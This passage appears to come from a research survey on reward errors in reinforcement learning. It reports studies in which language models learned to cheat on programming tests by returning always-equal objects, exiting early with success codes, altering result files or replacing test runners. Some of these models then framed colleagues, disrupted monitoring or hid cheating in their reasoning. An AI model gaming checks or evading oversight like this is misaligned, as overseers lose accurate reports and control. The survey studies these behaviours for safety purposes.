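A developer can also tell the learner when a reward is flipped. For example, a signal at the start of each episode could show a walking robot whether forward movement will earn or lose points. The reward then contains no noise, because the signal determines its sign. The robot has two tasks, walking forwards and walking backwards, and can learn a separate behaviour for each. Learning to walk backwards could help with forward walking if the tasks share skills such as balance, but it also takes up training time.

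A sign flip can also be correct because the situation has changed. In *Understanding when Dynamics-Invariant Data Augmentations Benefit Model-Free Reinforcement Learning Updates*, Corrado and Hanna (2023) create extra training data by mirroring what a robot has already done. For the Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, they swap the data for the front and back legs. A record of the robot walking forwards at speed $v$ becomes one of it walking backwards at the same speed, so the forward-progress part of the reward has to change from $v$ to $-v$. If the sign stayed the same, the learner would be wrongly rewarded for going backwards.

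The mirrored record must also be physically possible. Corrado and Hanna first had to correct some of the simulated robots, including a walker whose left foot had about twice the friction of its right. Without the correction, its mirrored records would have described movements the simulator could not produce.

Their experiment with the Ant compared different ways of using mirrored data, so it does not show how much mirroring helps compared with training without it. Learning was slightly faster when the robot trained on each mirrored record fewer times. The benefits were clearer on tasks where a robot arm moves an object to a target. For these tasks, they created extra data by changing the target in recorded attempts and recalculating the reward. In three of four tasks, the new data helped as much when none of it contained a success as when some of it did. The benefit came mainly from a wider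 range of situations, not from additional rewards.

### The evidence on random sign flipping

Random sign flipping does not appear to have improved learning in any controlled study. Khraishi and Okhrati's scaling factors are always positive, and Ma and colleagues add noise without reversing the reward. Flipping might still help in some task.

The closest evidence that random flips can help learning comes from Wang and colleagues. Their learners sometimes did better than with the true reward, but they trained on surrogate rewards rather than the flipped rewards themselves. In most other experiments with random flips, learning was slower or final accuracy was lower.

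A fair test at $p=0.2$ would compare flipped rewards with the original rewards, with the original rewards multiplied by 0.6, and with those scaled rewards plus zero-mean noise of the same variance as the flips introduce. The scaled rewards are needed because a learner might improve simply from smaller updates. The version with added noise would show whether flipping has any effect beyond that of scaling and noise. Because the walker's scores varied so much, the test would need far more than ten seeds, and the researchers would have to choose the flip probability in advance.

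## What a wrongly rewarded learner carries beyond the task

A policy uses one network for all its tasks, so an update made for one task can change its behaviour on others. Suppose that training reinforces response $y$ to prompt $x$ with advantage $A$ and a small step size $\alpha$. The log-probability of a different response $y'$ to a different prompt $x'$ then changes by approximately

$$\alpha A\;\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y'\mid x')\cdot\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$$

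The product of the two gradients is large if both responses depend on the same parts of the network in the same way. If the product is positive and $y$ has a positive advantage, $y'$ also becomes more likely, even though $y'$ itself was never scored.

For example, suppose a policy's tendency to cheat on a task is the sum of two scores, one shared by all tasks and one specific to that task. At first it cheats about 5% of the time on each of two tasks. Rewards for cheating on the first task raise the shared score and that task's specific score equally. By the time the policy cheats on the first task 95% of the time, it cheats on the second 50% of the time, without any training on it. If the shared score has half the weight in the sum, and so rises half as fast as the specific one, the policy cheats on the second task about 15% of the time.

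Under GRPO, rewarding a correct final answer also reinforces the reasoning that came before it, whether or not that reasoning was sound.

All of these side effects can also occur when the rewards are correct. To attribute one to reward errors, researchers need a comparison model trained the same way on correct rewards.

### From cheating on tests to other misbehaviour

In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied models that learned to cheat on programming tests. Golechha, Black and Bloom of the UK AI Security Institute tried to reproduce the study with public models, and they describe its design in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (2026).

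MacDiarmid and colleagues first taught a model how to pass tests without solving the problem, either in the prompt or by training it further on invented documents, such as news articles and blog posts. They then trained it with reinforcement learning on programming tasks that Anthropic uses for its own models. Three tricks worked on these tasks: returning an object that counts as equal to everything, ending the program with a success code before the tests run, and altering the file that reports the results.

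To see whether anything else had changed, the researchers ran six tests of *misalignment*, meaning behaviour that developers would reject, such as sabotage or deception. In some tests, the model answered open questions about its goals and wishes. In others, it played a company's AI assistant and could disrupt a monitoring system or frame a colleague for a violation. Yudelson and Ivanov (2026), in *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, summarize the outcome as strong and consistent misalignment on all six. Training on the documents alone did not have this effect, which suggests that the rewarded cheating caused it.

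Yudelson and Ivanov also list three remedies that worked for MacDiarmid and colleagues:

- Preventing the cheating removes the reward error itself.
- Safety training with human feedback on a wide range of situations leaves the error in place but counteracts its spread.
- *Inoculation prompting* tells the model during training that cheating is acceptable. The model still cheats, but it no longer has to disobey anyone to do so, so training should not strengthen a general tendency to disobey.

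*Conditional misalignment* (2026) argues that common interventions can hide this kind of misalignment until a particular context triggers it, so passing standard tests may not show that an intervention has worked.

#### The AISI replication

Golechha and colleagues trained four public models, Olmo 3 with 7 and 32 billion parameters and GPT-OSS with 20 and 120 billion, on competition problems where the same three tricks worked. When the prompt described the tricks and told the models not to use them, all four learned to cheat in most runs. When the models knew the tricks only from about 70,000 invented documents, the Olmo models learned to cheat but the GPT-OSS models did not.

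The table shows how often the Olmo models in the document experiment misbehaved after training. Each row is a separate run.

| Model | Framed a colleague | Disrupted monitoring | Questions about oversight | Open questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7B | 65.0% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 2.5% |
| Olmo 7B | 39.0% | 10.0% | 7.5% | 3.5% |
| Olmo 32B | 25.0% | 9.0% | 1.5% | 2.1% |
| Olmo 32B | 15.0% | 15.0% | 1.5% | 2.7% |

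Most of the misbehaviour appeared in one test. The researchers dropped two of the original six tests because they gave misleading results with these models. They also replaced the original grading, which counted gibberish and confused answers as misaligned, with a stricter standard.

For comparison, they trained the same models on the same problems with the tricks disabled. Olmo 32B was significantly more misaligned after training with the tricks enabled, so the faulty reward contributed. The evidence for Olmo 7B is weaker, because its comparison model also became somewhat more misaligned. The documents alone made Olmo 32B and GPT-OSS 120B more misaligned before any reinforcement learning, which did not happen in Anthropic's experiment. In another experiment, which combined the documents with the prompt, GPT-OSS 120B became significantly less misaligned.

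A KL penalty did not stop the cheating, but it seemed to change how the models wrote about it. Without a penalty, their reasoning often described the trick. With a penalty of $\beta=0.02$, they more often wrote as if they were solving the problem and then cheated. This may be because the penalty discourages writing about cheating, which the starting model rarely does. Misalignment was higher without the penalty, but Golechha and colleagues compared only a few runs and do not claim a causal link.

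Golechha and colleagues tested inoculation prompting with six versions of the prompt, some forbidding cheating and others asking for it. Their results were less clear than Anthropic's. Misalignment was rare and the error bars were wide, so they acknowledge that the experiment provides little evidence on whether inoculation prompting works.

#### Cheating without broader misalignment

Yudelson and Ivanov trained two public models, GPT-OSS 120B and Kimi K2.5, on varied programming tasks, many of which required different tricks. They gave the models no documents or hints about cheating, but both found ways to cheat. GPT-OSS often wrote "let's cheat" first, and it learned to replace the program that ran the tests with one that always reported success.

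Cheating spread to tasks outside the training set, including a chess game in which the model could tamper with its opponent, but it spread less to non-programming tasks. Both models still scored close to zero on the six misalignment tests, apart from occasional failures on the monitoring test that Kimi had also shown before training. Forbidding the cheating in the strongest terms, so that any cheating would be disobedience, didn't change these scores.

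Yudelson and Ivanov conclude that the models learned a collection of tricks and a mild preference for using them, not a bad character. The models are capable of becoming misaligned, since both did when the researchers trained them directly on examples of harmful code. The invented documents in the other two studies may matter because they present many tricks as one kind of behaviour, possibly one that the model associates with malicious characters. The training may also have been too short or the settings poor.

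Training can change a model in ways that a behavioural test doesn't detect. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes a version of GPT-4o that was trained on examples of cheating. The model gave no misaligned answers in the main evaluation, but an internal feature that the researchers associate with a "toxic persona" was more active than in a comparison model trained without the cheating. This supports the idea of a shared disposition, although the training used examples instead of rewards.

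Models that are rewarded for cheating on one task reliably cheat on similar ones. Whether the cheating spreads further seems to depend on the model and on what it has learned about cheating.

### Cheating learned from honest answers

Even correct labels can make cheating more common. *Training a reward hacker despite perfect labels* gave GPT-4o-mini programming problems along with their tests, one of which was wrong. A program could pass every test only by treating the faulty one as a special case. When also instructed to pass the tests even if this required special cases, the model cheated in 28% of its answers.

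They then sampled ten answers per problem, discarded every answer that cheated, and checked the rest by hand, which left 146 honest answers. They trained the model to imitate these answers, including the reasoning, but removed the instruction to cheat from the prompt. The model then cheated more often than before on new problems of the same kind. When they kept the instruction in the prompt during training, the model cheated less often.

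The researchers attribute the increase to the reasoning. The answers were honest, but half mentioned the tests, 32% stated an intention to pass them, and 20% noted that one test was wrong. Training reinforced this attention to the tests along with the honest programs.

Readers raised several objections:

- The method resembles a known technique in which developers train a model on answers to a detailed prompt and then leave the prompt out, so that the model behaves as if the prompt were still there. On this view, the increase is less surprising.
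- Filtering may favour problems where cheating is difficult, so the data would contain talk of cheating mainly where it could not succeed. Sampling ten answers per problem reduces this bias, because even a problem that invites cheating usually yields one honest answer.
- The judge, a language model, may have missed some cheating. The researchers did find two or three such cases by hand and removed them. They had also first seen the effect in a multiple-choice version that needed no judge.
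- They did not train a model on the programs without the reasoning. Without this comparison, the reasoning is a plausible cause but not an established one.

The effect also depended on the starting model. The same 146 answers made GPT-4o cheat more but made GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which already cheated often, cheat less. For every model, removing the instruction led to more cheating than keeping it.

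The model here imitated selected answers, so this was not reinforcement learning in the strict sense, and there was no reward error. The cause was a mismatch between the prompt that produced the answers and the prompt used in training. Ordinary GRPO uses the same prompt for both, and the researchers think this mechanism is almost certainly not why today's leading models cheat. But GRPO would reinforce suspicious reasoning that happened to end in an honest answer.

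### Problems a model could once solve

A model's average score can rise while it gets worse at many individual problems. In *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Lin, Kuai and colleagues (2026) tracked accuracy on each problem during training with majority-vote rewards, the method introduced by Zuo and colleagues. Across three models and two sets of mathematics problems, accuracy fell on 21.6% of problems, while only 0.7% went from unsolved to solved.

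Lin and colleagues describe the 21.6% in one place as a share of the problems that the models could solve initially. Their figures for MATH-500, which supplied most of the problems, fit a share of all problems better:

| Model | Score before | Score after | Problems degraded | Problems learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 43.9% | 52.1% | 53.8% | 0.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 77.2% | 81.0% | 13.8% | 0.6% |
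| Qwen3-4B | 52.9% | 89.1% | 0.8% | 0.4% |

Llama accounts for more than three quarters of the degraded problems, so the overall figure is a poor guide to a typical model. The small number of learned problems also understates what the training achieved, which was mostly to make models more reliable on problems they could already solve some of the time. The definition of learning excludes these improvements, so Qwen3-4B gained 36.2 points while learning almost nothing by that measure.

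Wrong rewards explain part of Llama's losses. On the MATH-500 problems where Llama got worse or never became reliable, the correct answer won about 58% of the early votes but almost none in the last third of training, so by then correct answers hardly ever earned a reward. Lin and colleagues found that the winning answer changes often before this happens and then stops changing, a warning sign that can be detected without reference answers.

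Their remedy reduces the reward while the winning answer is unstable, gives a small reward to other answers with at least a quarter of the votes, and skips many updates on problems that have settled after a period of instability. With Llama, it cut the share of degraded problems from 60.2% to 28.0% and raised the average score on four tests from 24.1% to 29.2%. Large losses are not inevitable, since the two models in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* still solved most of the problems that their initial votes had solved and occasionally solved new ones.

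*Learning to Solve, Forgetting to Retain* (2026) tracked individual problems under correct rewards, which Lin and colleagues did not do. It used ordinary GRPO with a verifier. Over 450 steps, the model solved about 500 problems at least once, but late in training it was failing about 190 of them. Reviewing earlier problems reduced this number to about 155.

Forgetting is therefore not unique to wrong rewards, although these counts probably overstate it. Even if its ability never changes, a model that solves a problem 30% of the time has a 97% chance of solving it at least once in ten checks and a 70% chance of failing the next one. The loss of general knowledge that Cai and colleagues measured under noisy rewards is easier to attribute to the reward, because the same training with accurate rewards didn't cause it.

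### Correct answers with unreliable reasoning

A verifier that checks only the final answer does not directly reward good reasoning. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues, 2026) uses two measures to test whether training improves the reasoning anyway.

*Causal importance* measures how much a model's answer depends on its written reasoning. The researchers cut the reasoning off after each token and made the model answer at once. If the reasoning has $T$ tokens, $p_k$ is the probability of the model's original answer after the first $k$ tokens, and $p_T$ is its probability after all of them, then

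$$\mathrm{CIR}=\frac1T\sum_{k=1}^{T}\mathrm{JS}(p_k,p_T)$$

where JS, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is zero if the two probabilities are equal and grows as they differ. If the model is as sure of its answer at the start as at the end, the measure is zero, and the reasoning played no part in the choice.

*Sufficiency* measures whether the reasoning is clear enough for someone else to follow. Another language model reads the reasoning with the answer removed, once with the question and once without it. The reasoning counts as sufficient if that model gives the same answer both times. The test is lenient, since reasoning can pass with steps missing.

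Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B separately on 40 kinds of puzzle with correct rewards. The causal importance of the model's reasoning fell on 19 of them, and its sufficiency fell on 17. By the end of training, causal importance was below 0.1 on 18. On a matrix puzzle, for instance, accuracy improved while the reasoning shrank to a vague plan without intermediate results. Both measures rose reliably only on puzzles where accuracy improved by more than 50 points.

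On many puzzles, the model may not have needed to write out its reasoning. Where both measures ended up low, a model trained to answer directly did about as well or better. The accuracy gains were therefore real, but someone checking the model by reading its reasoning would have learned little about how it reached its answers.

Whether this counts as a reward error depends on what the designer wants. If the true reward depends only on a correct answer, the verifier made no mistakes. Gupta and Joshi point out that if it also requires valid reasoning, a correct answer reached through flawed steps is a false positive. Yu and colleagues found that adding both measures to the reward improved the reasoning without lowering accuracy, and a little training on good worked examples beforehand also helped.

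### Rewards that do not depend on the answer

Rewards can also affect how quickly a model learns its next task. *Prior Action Control Causally Alters Language-Model Plasticity* (Schulz, 2026) adapts a classic animal experiment in which two dogs received the same electric shocks but only one could end them.

Schulz made pairs of identical copies of Qwen3-0.6B. Each copy played a game in which it chose A or B twice. For one copy in each pair, the sequence "B, then A" earned a reward 90% of the time and any other sequence 10% of the time, which gives a $J$ of 0.8. The other copy received the same rewards in the same order, whatever it chose. Both copies also received a small penalty for choosing B first. After 64 updates, both copies learned a new version of the game with different answer tokens and several possible target sequences.

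The copies whose rewards had depended on their answers learned faster in all eight pairs. Their average gain in expected reward during the new task was 4.0 percentage points larger than that of the other copies (95% confidence interval 2.8 to 5.2), but both reached about the same performance after 16 updates. The faster learning also appeared with other starting models and with a model about three times as large.

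Schulz then asked whether one copy had benefited or the other had suffered. He trained more copies without any rewards from the first game, using only the supervised practice on another game that every copy received. Copies with rewards that depended on their answers gained 3.8 points more than these reference copies. Copies with unrelated rewards gained 0.6 points more, a difference that could be due to chance. The informative rewards therefore improved later learning, and the unrelated ones had little or no effect on it.

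Much of the benefit came from practice. The copies with informative rewards chose "B, then A" in 99% of their games, while their twins did so in 15%. When Schulz trained a copy to imitate the first group's choices without the individual rewards, it gained 3.4 points over the reference copies, nearly as much as the 3.8 points gained with rewards.

In a second experiment, he removed this difference by giving both copies the same prewritten answers and the same number of rewards. In one copy the rewards always followed "B, then A", and in the other they followed randomly chosen answers. The first copy again learned a new task faster, by 8.7 points, in all 16 pairs. This experiment had no reference copies, so it does not show how much of the gap is benefit and how much is harm. The rewards pushed the first copy in the same direction at every step, and Schulz notes that this consistency alone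 may explain the advantage.

The experiments compare informative rewards with uninformative ones, not right rewards with wrong ones. "B, then A" was correct only because the game rewarded it, so a verifier that always rewarded the same mistake might speed up later learning just as much. Schulz suggests that partly random rewards, such as those from an inconsistent judge, would slow later learning in proportion to their randomness. In the second experiment, he tested only the two extremes, using simple games and small models that already knew the rewarded sequence.
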